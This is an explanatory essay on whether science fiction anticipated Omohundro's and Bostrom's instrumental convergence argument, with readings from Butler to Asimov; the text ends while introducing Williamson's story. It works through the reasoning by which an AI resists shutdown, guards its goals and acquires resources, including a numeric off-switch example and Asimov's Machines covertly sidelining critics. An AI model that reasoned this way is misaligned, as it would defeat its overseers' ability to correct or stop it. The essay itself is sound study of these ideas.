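# Did Science Fiction Anticipate the Argument for Convergent Instrumental Drives in AI?

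## What is the argument for convergent instrumental drives, and what would count as anticipating it?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will share certain instrumental goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. An agent is anything that chooses its actions by how well they serve some goal, whether it is a person, a company or a program. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it pursues only because it helps with a final goal. For example, if a woman wants to visit her sister, getting a train ticket is an instrumental goal.

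The claim implies that a capable AI with a harmless task would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if nobody had given it a will to live. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom put the argument into its standard form between 2007 and 2012. Stories about machines that refuse to be switched off are decades older, and the most famous of these machines is probably HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). But a machine in a story can behave exactly as Omohundro and Bostrom would predict for different reasons, such as terror, so we need the argument in some detail to tell the cases apart.

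### Omohundro's chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) set out to show that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm. He posted the paper in November 2007, and it was published in conference proceedings the following February. The published text, Omohundro (2008), opens with a chess-playing robot. He argued that unless its designers take special care, the robot will resist attempts to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety.

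In *AGI-08 Talk*, which was based on the paper, Omohundro (2009) defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, regardless of what the goal is or how engineers built the system. A chess robot can't play chess while it is switched off, so any course of action that ends in shutdown scores very badly by the robot's own standard, and the robot will work to avoid it. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduced the argument to one sentence and reported that his nine-year-old nephew could explain it to his friends.

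Self-protection is only one item on Omohundro's list, and he came to it late in the talk. He began with self-improvement. A system that improves its own software benefits for as long as it runs, but a botched change that altered its goals would do damage for just as long. So the system has reason to study its own workings and to write its goals down explicitly as a utility function (a rule that assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is). It also has reason to weed out inconsistent preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel. He then reached the drives that matter most for fiction: to protect the utility function from tampering, to protect the system itself, and to acquire space, time, energy and matter.

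Omohundro's list of drives changed between papers. *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (Omohundro 2007) named four: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro 2013) replaced creativity with self-improvement. The 2013 paper is also the bluntest about consequences. If a chess robot expects a roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, it has reason to stop him permanently, because a utility function that is only about chess doesn't penalize murder.

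Omohundro used "drives" to mean "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The word has caused some confusion because it suggests an urge. Bostrom objected to it for this reason, arguing that filing a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

### Bostrom's general version

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) paired the argument with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. A highly intelligent machine might have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on one island. Bostrom argued that an observer who knows nothing about a machine's final goal can still predict some of its instrumental goals, because a few things are useful for nearly any final goal.

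He argued that an agent with a final goal that reaches some way into the future has a reason now to preserve itself, because in many scenarios it can make success more likely by being around to act later. Humans usually value their own survival for its own sake as well. A designer could build a machine that didn't, and it would still have the instrumental reason to survive.

His full list has five entries, most of which line up with Omohundro's.

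| Bostrom's instrumental value | Omohundro's nearest drive | Why it helps with most goals | Limits that Bostrom stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Self-protection | An agent that still exists can still act | The goal must reach into the future; software that copies itself may not need any particular copy |
| Goal-content integrity | Protecting the utility function | A later self with other goals will not serve the present ones | Promises, other agents' preferences, goals about one's own goals, storage costs |
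| Cognitive enhancement | Self-improvement and rationality | Better decisions | Good advice is at hand, thinking costs too much, or the goal requires ignorance |
| Technological perfection | Efficiency | More output from the same inputs | Development costs more than it returns, or a final value forbids it |
| Resource acquisition | Resource acquisition | Matter and energy serve almost any project | Crude technology, or rivals who already hold the resources |

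Goal-content integrity, or goal preservation, is the least familiar of the five. It is an agent's resistance to having its final goal changed. Omohundro's chess robot would resist an attempt to make it play checkers as well as chess, because checkers would take time away from chess. Both authors allowed exceptions. Omohundro described three in his talk: a highly unusual utility function that refers to its own contents, a utility function so large that the system gains by deleting parts it never uses, and a case he credited to Carl Shulman, in which an agent deliberately acquires a desire for revenge and lets its enemies know, to deter them. He later added that a defeated military system would accept a partial rewrite of its goals if the alternative was destruction.

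The two men differ more over rationality. Omohundro expected a self-improving system to remove every inconsistency it easily could, since someone might exploit it. Bostrom saw no strong general reason to do so, because an agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by holding some incoherent beliefs.

Bostrom took the stronger position on resources and denied that a modest goal guarantees modest behaviour. A machine told to make 32 paperclips could finish the job and then keep acquiring equipment to check repeatedly that there were 32 and that each met the specification. Each check is worth less than the last, but the machine has no reason to stop if it has nothing better to do and checking sacrifices nothing it values.

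### A worked example

Suppose a machine scores 1 if it finishes its task and 0 if it does not, and there is a 30% chance that someone will switch it off first. The machine could disable the switch, but the lost time and effort would lower its score by 0.05. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.7 × 1 = 0.70. If it disables the switch, it is certain to finish and scores 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. A machine that picks the option with the higher expected score will therefore disable the switch, even though survival is not part of its goal.

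The comparison would still be 0.70 against 0.95 if the machine were fetching coffee, cataloguing a library or proving a theorem, because the calculation doesn't depend on what the task is. More generally, if the task is worth *V*, disabling the switch reduces that value by *c*, and the chance of an early shutdown is *p*, then resistance is the better choice whenever *pV* is greater than *c*. With the numbers above, this is true as long as the risk of shutdown exceeds 5%. The argument is general because almost any task can be given a value *V*.

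The same sum covers goal preservation and resources. Suppose that the 30% risk is of somebody giving the machine a new goal rather than cutting its power. The original task goes unfinished either way, so the figures are again 0.70 and 0.95. Or suppose that extra computers, at a cost of 0.05, would raise the chance of success from 0.70 to 0.90. Buying them yields 0.85, and the machine should buy them. (If it can steal them for less, and nothing in its goal counts against theft, it should steal them.)

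The comparison can also come out the other way:

- **The task ends before any shutdown could come.** The risk is then zero, and the machine gets 1 by leaving the switch alone and 0.95 by disabling it.
- **Being off is the goal.** If shutdown itself is worth 1 and nothing else is worth anything, leaving the switch alone yields 0.30 and disabling it yields −0.05.
- **Interference carries a penalty above the gain.** Disabling the switch gains the machine 0.25 on balance. If its designers attach a penalty of 0.40 to tampering, disabling is worth only 0.55, and the machine leaves the switch alone.
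- **Someone else will finish the job.** The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes two AIs with the same goal, where the weaker one may do best to destroy itself and leave the field to the stronger. If a successor is sure to complete the task, shutdown costs the machine nothing.

The argument also holds only if the machine knows that the switch exists, has some way to disable it, and chooses in roughly this way, by weighing outcomes against a goal. A machine that only follows a fixed list of steps has no such reason to resist, however clever the steps are. Critics have strongly questioned whether real AI systems resemble the machine in the example, and how much follows even if they do.

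### What Turner and colleagues proved

Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally that their conclusion holds for almost any goal, or for a wide range of goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; published 2021) turned part of that argument into a theorem. The paper uses Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and each action has a known probability of leading to each state. A reward function, which gives every state a number, represents the final goal. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible.

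Suppose that an agent can settle permanently in one of three states: off, room A or room B. There are six ways to assign three different rewards to these states, and "off" receives the largest reward in only two of them. In the other four, the agent does best to stay on. With 999 rooms instead of two, "off" is best in one arrangement out of every thousand. The proof relies on this kind of swapping. Whenever a reward function makes shutdown the best outcome, exchanging the reward for "off" with the reward for a room gives a reward function that makes shutdown the wrong choice. "Most" here means that, for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements favour staying on as favour shutdown.

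Turner and his co-authors defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measured it by how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged across many reward functions. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, optimal policies tend to keep options open and so to seek power. They used Pac-Man as an example of shutdown. If you keep the maze and the ghosts but replace the scoring with an arbitrary reward function, it is still usually best not to let a ghost end the game, because a living player can reach many more outcomes.

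The shutdown result applies only to optimal policies in finite environments, for agents that maximize average reward over the very long run, and it treats shutdown as a state the agent cannot leave. Turner and colleagues noted that trained systems are rarely optimal and that most real tasks hide some information from the agent, and they said they had not proved that superintelligent machines will seek power. Counting rearrangements of reward functions also does not estimate what will happen, because designers do not choose reward functions at random. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones.

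Nobody should expect a novelist to have proved any of this. But the theorem shows that the convergence thesis is about how many goals give an agent a reason to stay on, so a story about one machine with one mission is not enough to anticipate it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad splits Bostrom's thesis into two claims: that certain things would help with a wide range of goals, and that a wide range of intelligent agents will actually pursue them. He thinks the second is much harder to establish because agents usually care about more than one thing. Money would help him with many of his goals, for example, but he still would not rob a bank. Similarly, an author could have seen that survival is useful for any task without concluding that every machine would fight for it.

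### The test

Four questions, put to every story in the same order, separate the argument from its lookalikes.

1. Does the machine protect itself?
2. Does the author explain this by a felt, evolved or built-in drive, or derive it from the machine's task?
3. Does the author make the general claim, that the same derivation would hold for almost any task?
4. Does the author extend the reasoning to resources and to goal preservation?

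Question 2 matters most. A felt drive is self-preservation that the author explains by emotion, consciousness or will, as when a computer pleads for its life because it fears the dark. An evolved drive comes from selection, where the machines that happened to protect themselves lasted, or from spontaneous development, where the trait emerged as the system grew. A built-in drive is one that the designers put in directly, perhaps because the hardware was expensive. Derived self-preservation follows from the machine's task, because the task fails if the machine stops.

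Emotional language does not settle whether a story anticipates the argument. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2026) writes freely of AI systems' reasons and fears, but he explains in a note that readers can take such words as metaphor, since a system that pursues its objective capably will act as if it had these states. A character in a novel may call a computer "frightened" in the same loose way. The test is whether the fear itself explains the computer's behavior or the author gives a reason that would hold without it.

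A counterfactual check can supplement the four questions by asking whether the machine would still resist shutdown without its emotions, and then with a different task. If the resistance disappears along with the emotions, the drive was a felt one. If it survives that change but depends on some peculiarity of the mission, the author has derived self-preservation only for a single case. However, a machine with a built-in or evolved survival instinct would keep resisting through both changes, even though such instincts have nothing to do with Omohundro's argument. Question 2 has to decide those cases. It can help to imagine a task that the machine could complete only by being shut down. Derived self-preservation would then disappear, while an instinct would remain and interfere with the task.

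A story can also pass the check without getting a yes to question 3. Readers who already know the argument will generalise from a single well-reasoned case almost without noticing, and credit the author with the generalisation. The answer to question 3 therefore depends on what the book's narrator, characters or machines explicitly state.

Answering yes to all four questions would show only that a story anticipated the argument, not that it influenced it. To show anticipation, one needs the text and an earlier date. To show influence, one needs evidence that later authors took the idea from the story, such as citations, acknowledgements, interviews or at least a sign that they had read it. A forgotten magazine story might contain the whole argument and have had no effect on anyone, while a famous film with a frightened computer might have set a researcher thinking about off-switches without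 containing the argument. The date a story has to precede is also slightly uncertain. Turner and colleagues credit the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky with imagining a machine that turns the planet, people included, into computing resources in order to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. His example already contains the drive for resources, derived from a task with no malice in it. Omohundro's paper of 2007 and 2008 is still the natural point of comparison, because he stated the claim for systems of any design and worked through the drives one by one.

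## How has fiction usually explained a machine's wish to survive?

The oldest explanation is evolution. On 13 June 1863 the *Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter headed "Darwin Among the Machines" and signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, the future novelist, then a 27-year-old sheep farmer (The Marginalian, 2022). His letter applied the theory in Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, published less than four years earlier, to machinery. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a book chapter on early ideas about self-reproducing machines, tentatively credits the American botanist Asa Gray with making the comparison first, in a passage from 1860. It also finds at least three authors in the following twenty years who wrote at length about machines that reproduce and evolve.

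### Butler's evolving machines

Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* treats the lever, wedge, inclined plane, screw and pulley as the primordial species from which all later machines descend. Humans select among machines by improving those that serve them well and discarding the others. They also add self-regulating parts, which Butler expected to do the work of intellect one day. He predicted that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. To prevent this, he proposed in a mostly serious tone that people destroy every machine at once.

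The machines in Butler's letter don't want anything. He expected them to become masters of the earth, free of jealousy, greed and every other bad passion, and he thought they would need humans to reproduce them for a long time yet. They survive because people can't do without them. To anyone who objected that destroying all machines was impossible, he answered that this only proved human servitude had already begun. Such dependence can make a machine hard to switch off even if the machine has no goal.

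Butler expanded the idea in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). Its narrator visits a country whose people once destroyed nearly all their recent machinery, and translates the treatise that persuaded them. The treatise begins with machine consciousness, although a KQED article on AI in film claims that Butler "barely touched on" the subject in the novel. The treatise's author argues that machines may not always have as little consciousness as they do now, since a mollusc has little too.

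He then turns to a potato in a dark cellar, which sends its shoots towards the window and takes what it needs from any soil it reaches. He argues that we can call this cunning and say the potato knows what it wants, whether or not it feels anything. Omohundro and Bostrom similarly describe a machine as having goals because of how it acts. Butler, though, used the example to show that consciousness might turn up in unexpected places, and he didn't ask what a potato or a steam engine would do if somebody tried to get rid of it.

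The treatise explains how machines can compete without wanting to. They can't fight one another, so manufacturers do it for them, and any manufacturer who keeps bad machines and neglects good ones loses to a rival. The nearest thing to resistance is a joke that machines serve people only on condition that people serve them, since an engine whose owner neglects it will stop working or blow up.

Butler's answer to the second question of the test is therefore an evolved drive, and his answer to the first is only a doubtful yes. His reasoning covers both watches and steam engines, but it generalises across lineages of machines, not across goals. Selection explains why people find the machines in use hard to give up, but not how a new machine with no ancestors would behave. Omohundro's chess robot, by contrast, would have a reason to resist being turned off from its first day. Alan Turing later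 adopted Butler's conclusion, invoking *Erewhon* when he predicted that machines would take control, but he did not need Butler's mechanism.

### Pain and hatred in *R.U.R.*

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot". The initials stand for Rossum's Universal Robots, a company that makes artificial workers out of a living substance and sells them by the million. At the start of the play, the robots have no wish to survive. Domin, the general manager, is showing a visitor named Helena Glory around the factory when he asks a robot called Marius whether he is afraid of death. Marius says he isn't, and Domin explains that robots have no pleasures that would make them cling to life.

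In the same act the company's physiologist, Dr Gall, tells Helena that he plans to make the robots feel pain. Shocked, she asks why, and he says his reasons are industrial. A robot that feels nothing will put its hand into a machine and break a finger, or smash its head, without caring. Pain would protect it automatically. Helena asks whether this will make the robots happier, and Gall says it will make them less happy but technically more perfect.

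Gall's robots have a built-in drive to protect themselves, and the practical reason for it is surprisingly similar to the later argument for convergent instrumental drives. A robot with a broken hand is a worse typist, miner or soldier, so robots that look after themselves are more useful whatever their job is. However, the manufacturer does this reasoning, and the robot only gets a reflex. If a task required destroying its own hand, one of Gall's robots would flinch, whereas a robot that derived self-preservation from its task would go ahead.

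The revolt comes ten years later and has other causes. Its leader, Radius, smashes things in a fit of rage, and when Helena warns him that he will go to the stamping-mill (where the company destroys defective robots), he tells her to send him there. He wants to have no master and to be a master himself more than he wants to live. With the factory under siege, Gall confesses that he has secretly been changing the robots' temperament, mainly by making them more irritable. He says the altered robots are no longer machines, and that they know they are superior to humans and hate them.

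Čapek also offers other explanations for the revolt. Busman, who runs the company's commercial side, works out that Gall changed only a tiny fraction of the world's robots, and he blames the sheer number the company sold. In their proclamation, the robots say that they are stronger and more intelligent than man, who has become a parasite. They order all robots to kill every human being, spare the factories and mines, and then go back to work. Nobody in the play argues that humans were getting in the way of that work, though a reader who knows Omohundro's paper may wonder from the last instruction whether the robots killed people to keep it going.

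The robots develop a full wish to survive only in the last act, when they are wearing out and can't make more of themselves because Helena has burned Rossum's instructions. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, a companion chapter to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, compares the struggle over these instructions to a struggle for the robots' DNA. The robots tell Alquist, the one human they spared, that terror and pain have turned them from machines into beings with souls. When he begins to dissect one of them to rediscover how they are made, the robot cries out that he wants to live.

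At the start of the play, the robots are indifferent to their own survival. Gall proposes giving them pain as a reflex to protect the company's property. It has a larger effect than he expected, because by the end the robots feel a drive to live, and pain is part of the explanation of how they came to feel it.

### AM's hatred

Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) probably has the purest example of a felt drive in the genre. Three powers build giant computers to run a world war. One wakes up, links itself with the others, and calls itself AM. It kills everybody on earth except five people, whom it tortures for 109 years. According to Ted, the narrator, humans gave AM a mind without meaning to and left it nothing to do with that mind. AM can think, but it can't move about, make things or belong anywhere, so it takes revenge on humanity.

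AM guards its supply of victims rather than itself, because nobody left alive can harm it. When Ted and another prisoner realise they can end the others' suffering by killing them, they do so, and AM turns Ted into a soft, mouthless creature that can't kill itself. Under the counterfactual check from the previous section, this behaviour would disappear without AM's hatred. AM would have no other reason to keep anyone in torment, since its original task was to fight a war that ended a century earlier.

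Ellison's AM shows how little a story about a murderous computer needs the idea of a goal. AM was assigned to run a war and used the data from that assignment to kill, but the assignment explains only what AM was able to do. Ellison could have derived the slaughter from the war plan by having AM conclude that the enemy would stop fighting only when no enemy was left, but he made resentment the motive.

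### HARLIE makes himself indispensable

David Gerrold's novel *When HARLIE Was One* (1972) is harder to classify because its machine reasons so well. HARLIE is an experimental computer modelled on the human mind, and some directors of the company that owns him want to switch him off because he earns no money. He responds by designing a much larger computer, the Graphic Omniscient Device or G.O.D., which the company will need him to use, and by winning support for it inside the company.

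HARLIE wants the new computer because it will make him valuable, and he wants to be valuable because the directors won't switch off something they need. Both goals are instrumental, but he wants survival for its own sake. Omohundro's robot, by contrast, stays switched on so that it can play chess.

HARLIE would have to refuse a project that he could finish only by shutting down for good, even though a machine with that project as its final goal would accept, because the purpose of his projects is to keep him running. Gerrold hardly had to explain this, since a machine modelled on people can be expected to share their wish to live.

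Gerrold made explicit what Butler's letter only implied, that people will not switch off what they depend on. In Butler's version, the dependence builds up over generations without anyone planning it, while HARLIE creates it deliberately in the time the directors have left him. He is a good portrait of instrumental reasoning in a machine, but not an example of instrumental convergence. The novel has one machine with one final goal, survival, which the convergence argument is supposed to derive from other goals.

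### Skynet barely has an explanation

Skynet is the defence computer in James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) and *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991). In the first film, a soldier from the future briefly explains its motives. The military had connected the new, powerful computer to everything, and it became intelligent. It then saw all people as a threat, not only the enemy, and decided within a microsecond to exterminate them.

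In the second Terminator film, Skynet takes over strategic defence, learns at a geometric rate and becomes self-aware on 29 August 1997. When its operators panic and try to shut it down, it launches missiles at Russia because it knows that the Russian counterattack will destroy its enemies in America.

The convergence argument fits these events rather well. A defence network can't deal with threats while it is off, so anyone who tries to switch it off is an obstacle to its mission. The chance of shutdown was 30% in the previous section's worked example, but for Skynet it is close to 100%, so resisting would be worthwhile even if it set the mission back almost to the point of failure. But no character in either film reasons like this. The last thing the audience hears before the attempted shutdown is that Skynet has become self-aware, and it is just as natural to conclude that anything self-aware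 wants to live.

Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) came across this gap by accident in *SciFi-Benchmark*, when they had a large language model recall decisions by fictional machines and describe the context of each. The model described Skynet's nuclear strike as a logical step to preserve life on the planet. They report this as a mistake, and state that Skynet strikes because it sees humans as an existential threat to itself. Their correction is closer to the films, but it doesn't explain why Skynet minds being destroyed, and Cameron gave his audience very little to go on. On question 2, then, Skynet's self-preservation has no stated explanation, though the word "self-aware" hints at a felt drive.

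### What the surveys counted

None of this establishes what fiction *usually* does, though critics often make confident statements about it. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) asserts that most shows about AI failure develop the *Terminator* theme, in which a massive AI becomes self-aware and tries to destroy humanity, but offers no count. Literary Hub's *It's Been 100 Years and the Robots Still Haven't Taken Over* describes a recurrent plot about robots that are "programmed or autonomously motivated" to destroy the human race, a phrase that combines two possibilities this question needs to keep separate. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) likewise describes these as tales of AI "developing the will to survive", which assumes without checking that the machines feel a drive to survive.

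The most detailed attempt at a count is Sci-fi Interfaces' *Untold AI* (2018), a series of blog posts by Chris Noessel. It began at a retreat in Norway, where Noessel and eight workshop participants listed every AI in film and television they could think of. He then added titles from Wikipedia and the film database IMDb. The published list has 119 entries, from *Metropolis* (1927) onwards, and contains no prose fiction. Some franchises appear repeatedly, with five *Terminator* films and five *Transformers* films.

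Noessel asked what each title implies people should do about AI now, and tagged it with one or more lessons, which he called takeaways. He ended up with 35. Sci-fi Interfaces ranks them by frequency, and the ones below relate to self-preservation. The last column is an attempt to sort them by whether they describe what a machine does or why it does it.

| Rank out of 35 | Takeaway | What it records |
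|---|---|---|
| 3 | AI will seek to subjugate us | Behaviour |
| 6 | AI will seek liberation from servitude or constraints | Behaviour |
| 7 | AI will be evil | A cause: the machine's character |
| 10 | AI will spontaneously develop sentience or emotions | A cause: a change in its inner life |
| 14 | AI will seek to eliminate humans | Behaviour |
| 16 | AI will violently defend itself | Behaviour |
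| 23 | AI will be an unreasonable optimizer | A cause: how it pursues its goal |
| 25 | AI will resist changes to its goals | Behaviour |

In full, the sixteenth takeaway is that AI will violently defend itself against "real or imagined threats". The tag covers machines that fight out of fear as well as those that fight to finish a job, but its rank gives a rough idea of how common such scenes are. Elsewhere in the series, Noessel names the twelve titles he tagged with spontaneous sentience or emotions. Violent self-defence ranks lower, so it has at most about twelve titles, or roughly a tenth of the list.

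The causes in the table suggest that screen fiction relies more on evil and sudden sentience than on anything resembling an argument from goals. Noessel has a similar impression, and Sci-fi Interfaces complains that AI villains are often wrong "for no reason or a silly reason", such as inherent evil or a human motive like revenge. But he did all the tagging himself, and he described it as more of a craft than a science. Some of his decisions are debatable. For instance, *Terminator Salvation* (2009) is among the twelve titles tagged with spontaneous sentience, but *Terminator 2*, which gives the day Skynet becomes self-aware, isn't.

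Noessel then compared the stories with manifestos and books by people who think about the future of AI, to see which of their recommendations fiction had illustrated. By June 2018 he had found on-screen matches for 22 recommendations and none for another 27. One of the matched recommendations was "We must set up a watch for malicious AI (and instrumental convergence)". At first, this seems to suggest that film and television had covered the argument.

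The entry is much weaker evidence than it looks because it joins two things, and a plain villain with no reasoning behind it is enough to match the half about malicious AI. When Noessel picked the ten shows most in line with the science, *Person of Interest* was the only one that Sci-fi Interfaces credited by name with instrumental convergence. This television series about two rival surveillance systems ran from 2011 to 2016, so it can't have anticipated Omohundro, who had published his paper more than three years before it started.

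*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveys 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorts the human hopes and fears in them into four pairs. The hope for immortality is paired with the fear of losing one's identity, the hope for a life without work with the fear of becoming redundant, and the hope that machines will gratify our desires with the fear that people will no longer need each other. Machines that resist their makers fall under the fourth pair, the hope for power over others and the fear of an uprising. This pair covers Čapek's robots, AM and Skynet whatever their reasons for rebelling, so the scheme doesn't distinguish machines that resist out of fear from those that calculate that survival serves their goals.

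The newest and largest dataset measures how well machines behave. Sermanet and colleagues collected 824 works, including 95 scientific books about AI and robotics, and generated 9,056 questions about decisions the machines in them faced. People voted on the possible answers to 51 of these questions. The machines' decisions in the original stories matched human values only 21.2% of the time.

A low alignment score doesn't show whether a machine values its life or needs to stay on for its work. When HAL 9000 refuses to let an astronaut back into the ship, the decision counts against him whether he acts from fear or for the mission. The data are also a problem because Sermanet and colleagues used descriptions the model produced from memory, without processing the stories themselves. They accepted that some descriptions would be wrong, as with Skynet, because they were testing the ethics of robots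 and didn't need accurate plots for that.

Noessel's later series on the same material, Sci-fi Interfaces' *Gendered AI*, codes whether each machine is subservient and to whom, and reports that most AIs in screen fiction have free will. A machine with free will can have any reason, or none, for defending itself, so this finding doesn't show how fiction explains that behavior. AI Impacts' *Fiction relevant to AI futurism* collects stories and tags them by theme, such as "failure modes", and by scenario, such as "fast takeoff". Its compilers warn that many entries are incomplete.

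None of these surveys records why machines defend themselves in the sense that the test requires, so they would have missed derivation even if it were common in fiction. They do support the view that, in film and television, evil and spontaneous sentience are familiar explanations for what machines do, and that many villains come with little or no explanation. The works discussed above fit this pattern, but they are famous examples chosen to illustrate particular explanations, so they can't show how often each one occurs.

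A proper count would need two coders working independently from the texts themselves. They would first record whether a machine protects itself, and then whether the author attributes this to feeling, selection, design or the task, or gives no reason. The count would also have to include magazine fiction, which Noessel left out and which gave writers of the 1940s and 1950s the most room to work through the logic of a machine's orders. Frequency hardly matters to the question of who had the idea first, though, because a single early story with the right reasoning would be enough.

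## Which early stories made self-protection follow from a machine's orders?

In the 1940s and early 1950s, Isaac Asimov, Jack Williamson and Robert Sheckley wrote stories about machines that are neither angry nor afraid. The machines have orders to keep people safe, and most of the trouble comes from how thoroughly they carry out those orders. Asimov recalled in *Wonderful Worlds of SciFi Vol 9* that in 1939, at nineteen, he was tired of fictional robots that were unrealistically wicked or noble. He began to write about robots as machines that engineers had fitted with safeguards, like any other machine.

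### A robot as expensive as a battleship

The safeguards became the Three Laws of Robotics, which Asimov (1942) first stated explicitly in *Runaround*. Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. Under the Second, it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. Under the Third, it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the first two.

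In "Runaround", two engineers on Mercury, Powell and Donovan, need a kilogram of selenium to repair the equipment that shields them from the sun. They send a robot called Speedy to fetch it from a pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later he hasn't come back, and they find him running in circles around the pool.

Powell works out why. Volcanic gas near the pool contains carbon monoxide, which corrodes iron, and Speedy is mostly iron. The Third Law creates a "potential" in his brain that pushes him away from danger, and it grows as he gets closer to the pool. The Second Law pushes him towards the selenium, but only weakly, because Donovan gave the order casually. Speedy is stuck at the distance where the two cancel out. The men try to drive him off by throwing chemicals that give off more carbon monoxide, but he backs away only until the gas clears, then drifts back into his circle.

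Speedy's Third Law is unusually strong because his model is new, highly specialised and "as expensive as a battleship". The manufacturer has therefore given him a built-in drive to protect its investment, much like the pain that Dr Gall planned for his robots in *R.U.R.*

The circling shows that Speedy's caution doesn't come from his task. A robot that protected itself only to deliver selenium wouldn't circle for hours, since circling delivers nothing and the gas keeps corroding its joints. It would run to the pool or try another one. Speedy eventually fetches selenium from another pool, in about 42 minutes. But first Powell has to walk out into the lethal sunlight to make the First Law override everything else in Speedy's brain, and Donovan has to order Speedy to get the selenium at all costs.

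The Third Law also ranks last, so although it makes robots careful, it doesn't make them hard to switch off. A robot will obey a firm enough order even if doing so destroys it.

Asimov came close to a different explanation of self-protection in this story. Both men will burn to death if Speedy never returns, so a robot that knew this would have a reason under the First Law to keep itself in working order. But Powell doesn't consider this, and he explains Speedy's behaviour entirely by the strengthened Third Law and the weak order.

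### Susan Calvin's inference

Asimov used that reasoning eight years later in "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950). In the story's future, four enormous computers called the Machines direct the world's economy. They have the same kind of brain as his robots and obey the same laws. Small things have started to go wrong. World Steel is producing too much, a canal in Mexico is two months late, and output has dropped at a mercury mine in Spain. Deseret News (2026) describes the Machines as starting to "glitch".

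Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, suspects sabotage. Many of the people involved belong to the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful executives who resent taking instructions from computers. Byerley thinks they are ignoring the Machines' answers to discredit them, and he plans to outlaw the group. He consults Susan Calvin, an elderly expert on the psychology of robots, who tells him that nothing is wrong. Her argument has five premises, and she makes Byerley supply one of them himself:

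1. The Machines are robots, so they follow the First Law.
2. They work for humanity as a whole, so for them the First Law means that no Machine may harm humanity or, by doing nothing, let humanity come to harm.
3. Economic dislocation harms humanity more than anything else.
4. The likeliest cause of economic dislocation in the future is the destruction of the Machines.
5. The Machines can work this out as well as Calvin and Byerley can.

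Calvin concludes: "Their first care, therefore, is to preserve themselves, for us." The Machines do this by making errors that ease members of the Society out of positions where they could do damage. One member, Rama Vrasayana, lost his iodine plant because a Machine allowed a more efficient competitor to open in the same city and didn't warn him. Another, Francisco Villafranca, lost his post as the canal's chief engineer after a cave-in. He insisted that the Machine had first given him different figures. Neither man is badly hurt, because a Machine may harm a person only slightly, and only to protect a greater number.

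Calvin doesn't mention the Third Law in this argument, and all five premises would still hold if Asimov had never given the Machines that law. The Third Law couldn't have justified the Machines' behaviour anyway, because it gives way to the First, which forbids a robot to make a man lose his factory merely to save itself. Only a danger to humanity can outweigh the harm to Vrasayana.

Deriving self-preservation from the First Law therefore moves it from the lowest priority to the highest. Speedy would enter a furnace if Powell or Donovan ordered him to, but Byerley couldn't order the Machines to shut down, because the First Law overrides orders. Calvin accepts this and tells Byerley that nobody can stop the Machines.

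Calvin's reasoning fits the formula that resistance is worthwhile whenever *pV* is greater than *c*. *V* is the prosperity of 3.3 billion people and *c* is the damage to a few executives' careers, so the Machines have reason to act even if the risk *p* is tiny. They also have the knowledge and the means to act. Calvin explains that when an executive disobeys a Machine, the disobedience becomes part of its data, and the Machine slants its next answers so that the executive does the right thing by disobeying them.

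Her fourth premise is probably the weakest. Lincoln Ngoma, who administers Africa and most of South America, tells Byerley that his people could manage without their Machine, though perhaps not as well or as quickly. If he is right, losing the Machines would be a setback but not necessarily the greatest threat to humanity. Byerley is more pessimistic and expects a return to "the law of the jungle" if people abandon them. The argument also depends heavily on the second premise, that the First Law's meaning changes for a robot that serves everyone. Calvin only infers this change, since no engineer rewrote the law.

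Calvin admits that she is guessing, based on a lifetime's experience with robots. Her only direct evidence is that when Byerley asked a Machine to account for the steel figures, it replied that the matter "admits of no explanation". She takes this to mean that the Machine refused to explain because people would be unhappy if they knew the truth.

The Machines could also lose their reason to survive. Calvin speculates that humanity might be happier in a farming society with fewer people, and says that, if so, the Machines would have to lead people there. If such a society would be better off without any Machines, they would have a reason to dismantle themselves once they had brought it about, whereas a survival instinct would work against this. Asimov doesn't take the idea that far, but it follows from Calvin's premises and confirms that the Machines' self-preservation is derived.

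### Guarding people and guarding Central

Williamson had written about such machines three years earlier in "With Folded Hands". *Astounding Science Fiction* published the story in its July 1947 issue, and the anthology *Doorway Into Time* later reprinted it. The main character, Underhill, sells clumsy household androids in the town of Two Rivers. A competitor arrives with small, black, graceful robots called humanoids, which obey a single rule, the Prime Directive: "To Serve and Obey, and Guard Men from Harm."

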